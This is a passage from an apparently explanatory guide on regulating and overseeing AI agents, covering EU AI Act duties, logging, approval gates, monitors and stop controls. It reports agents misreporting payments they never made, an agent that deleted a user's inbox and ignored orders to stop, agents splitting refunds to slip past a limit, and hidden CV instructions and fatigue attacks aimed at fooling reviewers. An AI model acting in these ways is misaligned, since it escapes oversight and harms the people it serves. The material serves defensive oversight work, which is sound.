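The shop could easily do the third by accident. Its refund agent already reads messages, compares them with a policy and drafts replies. A manager with 300 applications for ten warehouse jobs might give it the job advertisement instead of the refund policy and ask for a shortlist. Without any new code, the shop would have turned an agent subject to few legal requirements into a high-risk system. If a vendor had supplied the agent, the shop would also have replaced the vendor as its provider.

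The vendor would then no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to help the shop. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists the help required: enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. A vendor does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the shop would have a provider's duties for an agent whose instructions and test results it may never have seen. The checklist for any new use of a bought agent should therefore include the question "Does the vendor exclude this use?" If the answer is yes, the buyer should normally drop the planned use.

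### When an agent has no particular purpose

The classification depends on the intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This definition works for a machine that scans luggage, but less well for a general office assistant that can read files, browse the web and send emails, because its provider may not know whether a customer will use it to plan a party or to choose whom to dismiss.

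The law firm DLA Piper (2026) offers one way to resolve this. It argues that the user decides what a general-purpose system is for, and so may take on the provider's duties if that use is high-risk. Under this approach, the maker of the assistant carries little legal risk until a customer uses it for hiring, and most of the risk then falls on the customer.

The Commission's draft puts more of the burden on the maker. Under paragraph 12, when a maker presents a system as broadly applicable, its intended purpose includes high-risk uses unless the maker's documents consistently limit the system's use or exclude those uses. The system is then high-risk from the start, especially when such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service won't be enough if the maker's advertisements show the system sorting CVs.

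The result for the shop depends on what the vendor wrote:

- If the vendor sold the assistant for "any office task" and excluded nothing, the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system. The shop that uses it for hiring is a deployer.
- If the vendor clearly and consistently excluded hiring, the assistant was not high-risk when the shop bought it. By using it for hiring, the shop changes its purpose and becomes the provider.

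Paragraph 12 stops a vendor from advertising an assistant for every use and then blaming the customer for relying on the advertisement. But vendors can still easily avoid the duties, because consistently excluding a use moves them to the buyer and, under the July amendment, can end the vendor's duty to help. A small employer is probably less able to test an agent for bias than the company that built it. Vendors could enforce an exclusion by having the agent refuse to rank applicants, but under the draft, limits need only be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials.

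Critics object that intended purpose is the wrong basis for deciding which rules apply to an agent. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, notes that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to discern. Nannini and colleagues, drawing on earlier legal scholarship, add that the Act assumes distinct products, stable risks and fixed roles, while agents adapt, delegate and act through chains of tools. For example, an employee might ask an assistant to sort invoices one day and shortlist job applicants the next. Under the Act's text, the second request arguably makes the employer a provider that needs a conformity assessment, which would be an odd result.

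The alternative, classifying agents by what they can do, would cover the general assistant without any argument over advertisements, but it would also put heavy duties on thousands of assistants that only sort invoices. Nannini and colleagues suggest a workable first step within the existing law, an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects. The shop already has most of this from its threat model. If the inventory shows that an agent can open the folder of job applications, someone should remove the access or explain why it is there.

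The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, a newsletter issue, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, according to its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

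### What the hiring agent needs before release

Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for a high-risk system. Most resemble items on the voluntary checklists, but here the provider has to be able to prove that it has met them:

| Article | What the provider needs | What this could mean for the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | A list of ways in which the agent could reject suitable people, and tests against measures set in advance |
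| 10 | Suitable, well-governed data | A check of past applications for gaps and for traces of earlier discrimination |
| 11 | Technical documentation | A description of the model, instructions, tools and test results |
| 12 | Automatic logs | A record of each ranking and of the tool calls behind it |
| 13 | Instructions for the deployer | A statement of how accurate the agent is, and for whom it works badly |
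| 14 | A design that people can oversee | A way for a recruiter to overrule or stop the agent |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Resistance to hidden text in a CV that tells the agent to rank its author first |

The Act sets no minimum level for accuracy or fairness, so the provider has to choose thresholds and justify them. An employer also needs the deployer's instructions and the logs to tell whether the agent has gone wrong.

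Article 15 may be the most demanding article for agents in practice. Nannini and colleagues argue that any cybersecurity standard for tool-using systems has to cover how the system's architecture limits privileges by means outside the language model. On this view, the Act would require roughly the access controls that IMDA's framework only recommends.

They go further and conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. No court has ruled on this, but it is hard to see how a provider could document the accuracy of a hiring agent that rewrites its own memory after every application and keeps no record of the changes.

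The provider also needs a quality management system and a plan for post-market monitoring, which is the duty to keep collecting data on the system once it is in use. It then carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. The provider of a hiring agent does this check itself. According to a recital in the European Union's July amendment, outside assessment bodies currently have a role in only one of the Annex III uses, biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Finally, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in the EU's database.

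Self-assessment is cheaper and faster, and few outside bodies know how to test an agent. The July amendment lists codes for the kinds of technology that assessment bodies may be qualified to examine, and it puts "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies not covered elsewhere. The weakness of self-assessment is that the company with the most to gain from release decides whether the agent is ready. The company has some reason to be careful, because a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

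Employers that deploy a high-risk system at work must first inform their workers and the workers' representatives, and must tell applicants when such a system helps to make decisions about them. Some deployers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before use. These are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, so a shop that uses AI to hire warehouse staff would normally be exempt from this assessment. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission published a draft template for the assessment in November and is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

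A staged rollout needs more care for the hiring agent than it did for refunds. Letting the agent rank even 50 real applicants counts as real use, so the provider has to complete the paperwork first. Article 60 of the Act allows tests in real conditions before release, but the provider needs a testing plan that the authorities have approved and, in most cases, the consent of the people involved. It is simpler to run the agent on old applications, where its mistakes can't lose anyone a job.

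### When the duties apply

Many older guides give August 2026 as the date for high-risk systems. The July amendment moved it. The Official Journal published the amendment on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later. With the model duties, which apply separately, the dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and the duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
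| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and enforcement of the model duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including hiring |
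| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The legislators gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that should enforce the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest. The standards matter because authorities presume that a system meets a requirement if its provider follows the official harmonised standard for it. Without them, the provider has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy is.

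An employer in the EU can start using a hiring agent in December 2026 without meeting any of Articles 9 to 15, although discrimination and data protection laws already apply. The employer might remain exempt even after the high-risk duties for hiring begin on 2 December 2027, because the amended Article 111 applies them to a system in use before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission's draft guidelines still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for this exemption, but they were written before the amendment was final.

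This exemption suits a machine that stays the same for ten years. Agents change much more often, and a new model or a new tool could well count as a significant change. A vendor that rushes to release a hiring agent in November 2027 may therefore gain only a few months, or have a reason to put off safety improvements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

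### What applies to the refund agent now

Even without the high-risk duties, the refund agent has a short legal checklist. The main item is Article 50, which, according to the law firm Covington, requires providers of chatbots and virtual assistants to tell people clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are interacting with an AI system. The shop can do this in the first line of the chat. The rule has an exception for cases where this is obvious, but a customer who receives a friendly email signed "Sam" could reasonably think that Sam is a person.

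Providers must also mark AI-generated text so that software can recognise it. This probably covers emails that the refund agent composes, but not a fixed template into which ordinary software inserts a name. The duty has applied to new systems since August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. The Commission published guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July, less than two weeks before those duties took effect (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

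The Act's bans apply to every AI system. The Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. An agent that learned to wear down elderly customers until they dropped their claims could come close to violating both. The shop must also support its staff's understanding of AI, but the July amendment makes clear that it need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

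Other laws may require more than the AI Act does. The refund agent and the hiring agent both read names and addresses, so the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to both. If the customer is entitled to the £38 under consumer law, the shop must pay it even if its agent complied with Article 50.

### Duties on models and duties on agents

The language model inside the agent is regulated separately from the agent as a whole. According to Nannini and colleagues, when an agent runs on another company's model, the model developer is responsible for the model and the agent's provider is responsible for the system. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* makes the same distinction and notes that duties can apply at both levels.

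A developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to the companies that build on it, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", the developer also has to evaluate the model, try to attack it, reduce the risks it finds and keep the model secure. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, and can take the model's autonomy and use of tools into account. This is one of the few places where the features that make something an agent directly affect its legal status.

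Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's rule of thumb, a company that adapts a model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train, a third is about 3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on ten million words of old complaints takes roughly 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/300,000 of that threshold. The shop can therefore adapt the model to its refunds without taking on the model developer's duties. It can still become the provider of a high-risk system, since that depends on what the system is used for, regardless of computing power.

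An agent built on a compliant model can still be unlawful. The model's developer may have tested whether it helps people make weapons, but has no reason to know whether the shop's hiring agent marks down applicants with career gaps. A vendor's statement that its agent "runs on an AI Act-compliant model" therefore doesn't show an employer that the agent itself is lawful.

### China, Singapore and the United States

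China's rules treat the two agents in almost the opposite way. Its 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* apply to services offered to the public in China, but not to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A refund agent that chats with customers is therefore likely to be covered, while a hiring agent that only the shop's recruiters use is likely to fall outside, though data protection law still applies to it. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment and must file details of their algorithms, but a refund agent hardly seems to fit that description. China has since turned to measures and draft standards specifically for agents, but a draft standard is not binding until an authority adopts it and a law or contract relies on it.

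IMDA's framework is voluntary, so a company in Singapore can put either agent into use without showing anyone its risk assessment. But a customer or regulator might later ask why it ignored well-known advice.

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, and NIST is working on voluntary standards for agents. Binding rules come mostly from states and cities, and some are stricter than the EU's on a single point. Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The EU will let the provider of the same tool do its own assessment. New York employers must also publish a summary of the audit results and notify candidates in advance. The audit compares outcomes by sex, race and ethnicity, but does not cover security, logs or human oversight. Since January 2026, Illinois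 has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to notify people, but it does not require an audit first.

Other American measures concern model developers. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they release a new one. The 2026 federal arrangement covers access to frontier models before release. Neither requires the shop to do anything about its agents, although a delay in releasing a model would delay any agent that depends on it.

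### Agents that nobody releases

Laws that take effect at release leave a gap, because a company can use an agent for months without releasing it. The size of the gap depends on whether the law concerns the agent or the model.

Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, an employer that builds a hiring agent and keeps it in-house still counts as its provider.

The gap is larger for models, because the Act's duties begin when a developer places a model on the market. A recital extends these duties to some models that a company uses itself, but not to those used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release. A laboratory could therefore have hundreds of agents writing code and running experiments with an unreleased model, and argue that the main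 duties have not yet begun. Stakeholders have asked the Commission for clearer guidance on how far the research exemptions go.

The usual argument for applying legal requirements only at release is that engineers would test less if every prototype needed a conformity assessment, and testing makes agents safer. This is convincing for a prototype in a sealed sandbox, but much less so for an agent with internet access, which can damage other people's systems even before release.

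Uuk reports that in 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, cited a hack of the AI company Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents as an example of incidents that cross borders and are likely to recur. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies have changed in response. The AI Act allows it to ask partly because both companies already offer models in the EU. The Commission would find it harder to question a developer that had released nothing there, and even with OpenAI and Anthropic, its questions came after the incidents.

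California's law goes further. Large developers must cover internal use in their published safety frameworks and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of its catastrophic risks. The state doesn't approve the use in advance, and an agent that could do no more than empty a company's bank account falls far below the law's threshold for catastrophe. For ordinary internal agents, such as one that pays a shop's suppliers, checking before first use is still mostly left to the company.

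## Operation: monitoring, human approval and shutdown

After its staged rollout, the refund agent pays about 330 refunds a day, most of which no employee sees before the money leaves. The shop's control now depends on what it records, which actions must wait for an employee's approval, and how quickly someone can stop the agent. A weakness in one makes the others less effective. For example, an alert at 2 a.m. does little good if the only person who can switch off payments is asleep.

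### What to log, and what to believe

IMDA advises organisations to decide what their monitoring is for before they choose what to log. An engineer investigating days later why a refund went wrong needs a record of every step the agent took, while an employee who has to stop a bad refund needs only a few signals, but within seconds. IMDA gives priority to monitoring high-risk activities, such as payments and changes to database records.

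It also recommends monitoring several layers to help locate faults. Suppose the owner of the cracked kettle receives £83 instead of £38. The conversation layer holds the customer's messages and the agent's emails. The tool layer holds each call and its result, so it shows whether the agent requested £83 or the payment provider made the mistake. The reasoning layer holds the model's written plan, which might show that the model swapped the digits.

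An agent's written reasoning helps find faults, but it is weak evidence of what happened. IMDA warns that the reasoning may not faithfully explain the agent's actions, and in the Singaporean and Korean tests, agents reported payments they had never made. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) set a stricter rule in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* for agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago where a wrong command can damage an instrument. They want a searchable record of every tool call, its inputs and its result. An agent's statement that it has finished a job must never replace that record.

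They apply the same rule to permissions, so an approval in the agent's memory does not replace the authorisation record. If the refund agent has noted that a manager approved larger refunds for a certain customer, the payment tool should check its own records for that approval and ignore the note.

In auto mode, a setting of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Engineers remove the agent's explanations so that it can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. They also remove the results of tool calls, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. In Anthropic's tests, putting both back made the reviewer worse at catching dangerous actions. The drawback is that the reviewer can't tell whether the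 agent looked up a detail, such as a job number, or made it up.

### Protecting the log and the memory

IMDA wants organisations to ensure that nobody can delete the trajectories in which something went wrong. One common technique is a hash chain. For each log entry, software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and stores it in the next entry. If someone changes a £400 refund to £40, the entry no longer matches its stored fingerprint, and correcting the fingerprint creates a mismatch one entry further on.

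An intruder with enough access could recompute the whole chain. To make this detectable, the shop can copy the latest fingerprint every hour to a system that neither the agent nor its engineers can change. The agent's login should only let it add entries. Even then, the chain only protects entries that were recorded, so the shop still needs its monthly comparison with the payment provider's records.

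The agent's stored memory also needs checks. The shop already restricts it to fixed fields, but the agent can still fill one in incorrectly, such as by recording "photograph received" when the customer sent none. Every night, a program can compare the new entries with the shop's own records, flag any that disagree, and save a dated copy of the whole memory. If an engineer discovers that errors began on Thursday, the shop can restore Wednesday's copy and recheck the refunds made since then.

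Du and colleagues let agents propose new memories after an experiment, but a memory becomes authoritative only after testing, expert review and approval, and somebody must be able to roll it back. This process is practical in a laboratory that learns a few lessons per experiment. The shop handles 330 refunds a day, so it can't ask an expert to read every note, but it can require a review of any note that would affect more than one customer.

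### What each alert should trigger

IMDA describes several ways to raise an alert. The simplest is a fixed threshold, such as a certain number of repeated tool calls within a minute. Anomaly detection uses statistics or machine learning to find unusual behaviour. Organisations can also have one agent monitor another. Fixed thresholds are easy to test and explain, but they only cover problems that someone anticipated. Anomaly detection can find unanticipated problems, but it will also flag harmless changes, such as the rush of returns after Christmas, and may miss fraudulent claims that look ordinary.

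Someone also has to decide in advance what each alert leads to. In IMDA's scheme, a minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, a serious one halts the agent until a person has looked, and a catastrophic failure may call for termination and a fallback. The shop might start with these rules:

| Signal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Customers reply that a refund email was wrong | 5 in a day | An employee reads the conversations the next morning |
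| Share of claims that the agent turns down | Half as high again as last month | The head of payments reviews a sample the same day |
| Request for another customer's order | 1 | The order tool refuses, and an employee takes over the conversation |
| Refund requests for the same item | 3 in a minute | The payment tool accepts nothing from that conversation until an employee has read it |
| Refund email with no matching payment | 1 | The email waits for an employee |
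| Total refunds in a day | £22,000, then £25,000 | The head of payments gets a warning, then payments stop |
| No new log entries while the agent is working | 1 minute | Payments stop |

The second rule covers wrongful refusals, which none of the shop's limits can prevent. The last rule keeps the agent from paying out money while nobody can see what it is doing. Most of these numbers are guesses at first. Pre-release test results provide a starting point, and a few weeks of operation will show which alerts are unnecessary.

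### Why most alerts are false alarms

Unlike a small shop, a large online marketplace may not be able to investigate every alert. Suppose its agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 0.1% are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones.

- Of the 100 harmful actions, the monitor flags 90 and misses 10.
- Of the 99,900 harmless actions, it flags 999.
- Employees therefore receive about 1,090 alerts, of which 90 are real, or roughly one in twelve.

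If each alert takes two minutes to check, the marketplace needs 36 hours of work a day. An employee who has just dismissed eleven false alarms may also check the twelfth alert less carefully. A better catch rate would barely change this, since catching every harmful action would add only ten real alerts. Halving the false-alarm rate would remove about 500 false ones.

Anthropic has published comparable figures for auto mode, which works in two stages. A fast filter checks each action and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags something, the model takes a second look and reasons about it at length. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second stage, the rates were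 0.4% and 17%. At the marketplace, those rates would work out like this:

| Monitor | Real alerts a day | False alarms a day | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor in the example | 90 | 999 | 10 |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 93 | 8,492 | 7 |
| Anthropic's filter and second stage | 83 | 400 | 17 |

The second stage removes about 8,000 false alarms a day and lets ten more harmful actions through. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the missed actions can do. The 17% is also uncertain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and coding agents may not resemble a marketplace's agents. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

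The marketplace can also reduce false alerts by using the same monitor on fewer actions. If all 100 harmful actions are among the 10,000 payments and emails, and the other 90,000 are harmless lookups, then monitoring only payments and emails gives 90 real alerts and 99 false ones. Anthropic similarly skips the check for file reads and for edits inside the user's project. This works only if the lookups are harmless, which in the shop's case depends on the restricted order tool.

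Another solution is to make false alarms less disruptive. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer way. The system stops the agent and calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. However, this also gives a hijacked agent several more attempts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. A refund agent that can't pay £260 without approval might pay £150 and then £110, so the payment tool has to add up all the refunds on an order before it applies the £200 limit.

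### Which actions should wait for a person

An approval gate makes the agent stop until a human approves its next action. IMDA suggests gates for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as normal. Users may also set their own, for instance on purchases above a certain price. The shop already has gates for refunds over £200 and for emails in the agent's own words. It could add one for unusual cases, such as a claim on a three-year-old order.

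CodeBuddy, a coding agent that the Chinese technology company Tencent built and uses itself, shows how such rules can look in practice. Its default settings depend on the type of action:

| Action | Default |
|---|---|
| Read files or list folders | No approval |
| Edit files | Approval, which lasts for that session |
| Run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) | Approval, which is permanent for that project or command |
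| Fetch something from the network | Approval |
| Call an outside tool through MCP | Rules that allow, ask or deny, plus a trust check when a new server first connects |

Organisations and users can loosen these settings for a prototype and tighten them for a project that contains passwords or customer data. Oddly, shell commands, which can do almost anything, get the longest-lasting approval. Tencent compensates by monitoring commands as they run. In its example, a developer has permanently approved a command that downloads documentation. If the agent later adds a second instruction that writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

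CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. For example, it describes one long line of code as a full backup that leaves the original database unchanged. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) shows why this is needed. It analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and problems with how users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 of these, the approval request was uninformative in 31, and a few involved both problems. A request to run a setup script can look routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains.

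An agent's explanation of its own action has the same weakness as any other self-report. The shop's approval screen should therefore take the amount, the card and the purchase price directly from the shop's records and the payment provider, and display the agent's reasons separately. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action can be undone, because this may differ between actions of the same type. IMDA adds that some requests need more than a yes or no. A reviewer may want to edit a plan, and for high-risk actions a company can require a written reason.

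The stage at which a human approves the agent's work also matters. X0PA, a company that sells recruitment agents, leaves shortlisting and final selection to human recruiters, and trains them to recognise cases that the agents handle badly, such as unusual careers. If the shop's hiring agent ranked 300 applicants and a recruiter approved only the top ten, no human would have reviewed the other 290. The recruiter should also read a random sample of the applications near the bottom of the ranking.

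### Do people read what they approve?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to carry out an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they are evidently willing to say no when a request requires thought.

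Anthropic then directly tested how closely people check approval requests. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the software replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

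There are reasons to expect better results from employees. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its automatic reviewer works. But the testers did worse as the session went on, as tired reviewers would, and employees get tired too. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

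People did better in a smaller experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with 113 participants who were not software professionals. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as purchases and emails, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that participants who had to approve each action individually blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 54% for an automatic reviewer. One likely reason for the difference from Anthropic's result is that more than a third of the actions were bad, which gave participants reason to keep looking for problems. Anthropic's testers met only one bad action in a whole session.

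Yan also tested a popular remedy for approval fatigue, in which people set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. Participants with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour than those asked about each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When asked, they then approved most of the unwanted actions. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once setup time was included.

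Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how fatigue would affect an approval system. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of requests, called its capacity, and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending all 125 test actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions lowered that to 42%. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so the percentages don't predict how real employees would perform. The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by sending dozens of harmless requests before the harmful one. The shop should limit how many requests one employee handles in an hour and treat a sudden rise in requests as an alert.

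IMDA recommends checking whether reviewers are rubber-stamping by tracking their response time and their override rate, which is how often they reject or change what the agent proposes. It also suggests looking for individual reviewers whose decisions differ a lot from their colleagues'. An override rate of 2% could mean that the agent is very good or that reviewers aren't reading the requests. If a typical request takes 30 seconds to read and a reviewer approves it in three, the second explanation is more likely.

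A better check is to copy Anthropic's experiment. Every week the shop can slip a few false requests into the queue, such as a £240 refund for a £24 toaster, and count how many the employees reject. The payment tool must be set to refuse these requests even if an employee approves them. The shop should tell employees about the test, because that is fair and gives them a reason to keep checking.

### How experienced users supervise agents

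People can supervise an agent without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code and nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the data instead of reading it themselves.

New users of Claude Code, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore argues that rules should focus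 on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, and should not require approval of every action.

Less flattering explanations also fit the data. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some experienced users may simply have had more time to change the setting. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more corrections. The study also counts interruptions without showing whether they came in time to prevent harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%).

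This way of working also suits programming better than refunds. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise. A programmer who notices a mistake after five minutes can usually restore the earlier version of the code, but an employee who notices a wrong refund that late has to ask the customer for the money back. If the shop wants its employees to supervise by interrupting, it has to hold payments in a queue long enough for someone to cancel them.

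### Ways to stop an agent

"Stop" can mean several things, and the mildest response that contains the problem usually does the least damage to customers:

- Throttle: the payment tool accepts only ten refunds an hour. Most customers notice nothing, and employees gain time to investigate.
- Pause: the agent finishes its current tool call and waits, with its work so far intact.
- Redirect: an employee corrects the agent, for instance by pointing out that the receipt is for a different kettle, and it carries on.
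- Isolate: the shop cuts the agent off from its tools but leaves it running, so that engineers can examine it.
- Terminate: the shop ends the program and cancels its credentials, and the claims go to the customer service queue.
- Roll back: the shop restores the agent's memory, cancels queued refunds and corrects whatever else it can.

Even termination needs care. If the program ends after the agent pays a refund but before it records the payment, a restarted agent may pay the customer again. The payment tool prevents this because it blocks a second refund for the same item, a rule the shop added after its robustness test. Stopping the agent may not stop its work either. Twenty refunds already waiting with the payment provider will still go out unless the stop control cancels them, and any other agents the stopped agent started may keep running.

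The stop control has to sit outside the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. The shop's stop button should therefore cancel the agent's credentials and close the payment tool from a system the agent can't access. Singapore's advice on OpenClaw is also to put the kill switch where the agent can't tamper with it. Du and colleagues require that operators at the Advanced Photon Source be able to override an agent immediately, and they limit how fast it can issue commands.

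Rolling back is the least dependable of these responses because it works for the shop's own data but not for emails and payments. Some so-called rollbacks are new actions meant to make up for the first, such as sending an apology, and someone other than the agent should take them.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act makes much of this law for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control that halts it in a safe state.

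The refund agent isn't high-risk, so Article 14 doesn't apply to it. The hiring agent will have to comply from December 2027 if the shop first uses it then or later. For this agent, a safe state could mean that rejection emails stop and every application stays in the queue for a recruiter. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a hiring agent could rank applicants on its own and still comply, as long as a recruiter can understand the ranking and change it.

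Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out a weakness in how the Act divides oversight duties between providers and deployers. The provider must either build oversight into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. But Article 26 clearly obliges the deployer only to appoint competent people with enough training and authority, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend it if certain risks arise. The deployer must also follow the instructions in general, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this duty covers complex oversight arrangements. If they are right, a provider could design a good approval screen and the deployer could lawfully leave it switched off. A deployer that wants this protection should therefore require it in its own rules.

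### Can people keep up with an agent?

Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the usual controls suit agents. A kill switch triggered by specific events works only if somebody foresaw them, and an agent in a new situation may do something nobody foresaw. Rolling back requires a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. People can't follow several agents that work faster than anyone can read. In their view, Article 14 is based on the mistaken assumption that overseers can understand what an agent is doing in real time and can halt or reverse it.

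Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reach a similar diagnosis using the example of an agent that handles a professor's correspondence, with dozens of messages an hour. The agent saves little work if the professor approves each action, but if the professor only reviews overall patterns, harm may already have happened by the time a pattern is visible. They propose moving much of the oversight to before and after the agent's work. Beforehand, the professor sets the agent's rules, values and limits, and specifies when it must hand a case back. Afterwards, the professor inspects what happened and revises the rules. They regard this as an addition to live intervention, and as arguably in line with Article 14.

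The professor still needs foresight to think of the right rules, but a rule about effects, such as the shop's daily cap, works even if nobody foresaw the cause. The objection is harder to answer for harms that are hard to add up, such as a gradual change in tone that makes customers give up on valid claims. For these, the shop depends on sampling and on alerts like the one for an unusual share of refusals.

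Denying actions by default also reduces the need for foresight, because the shop lists the permitted actions instead of every dangerous one. IMDA recommends that the system refuse an action when no human supervisor can be reached, or when the agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. The shop has to accept that an unusual but reasonable request at 3 a.m. will wait until morning. For some agents, however, refusal is harmful. If a payroll agent stops on payday because the approver is ill, employees don't get paid, so the company needs a second approver and a manual procedure.

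Reviewing a plan in advance helps with the problem of speed, since a person can read one plan more carefully than forty separate commands. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people do engage with them. But an agent may encounter a malicious instruction after a person has approved its plan. The approval is only meaningful if the surrounding system restricts the agent to the plan, for instance by granting access only to the tools and orders the plan mentions, and asks for approval again when the agent needs more.

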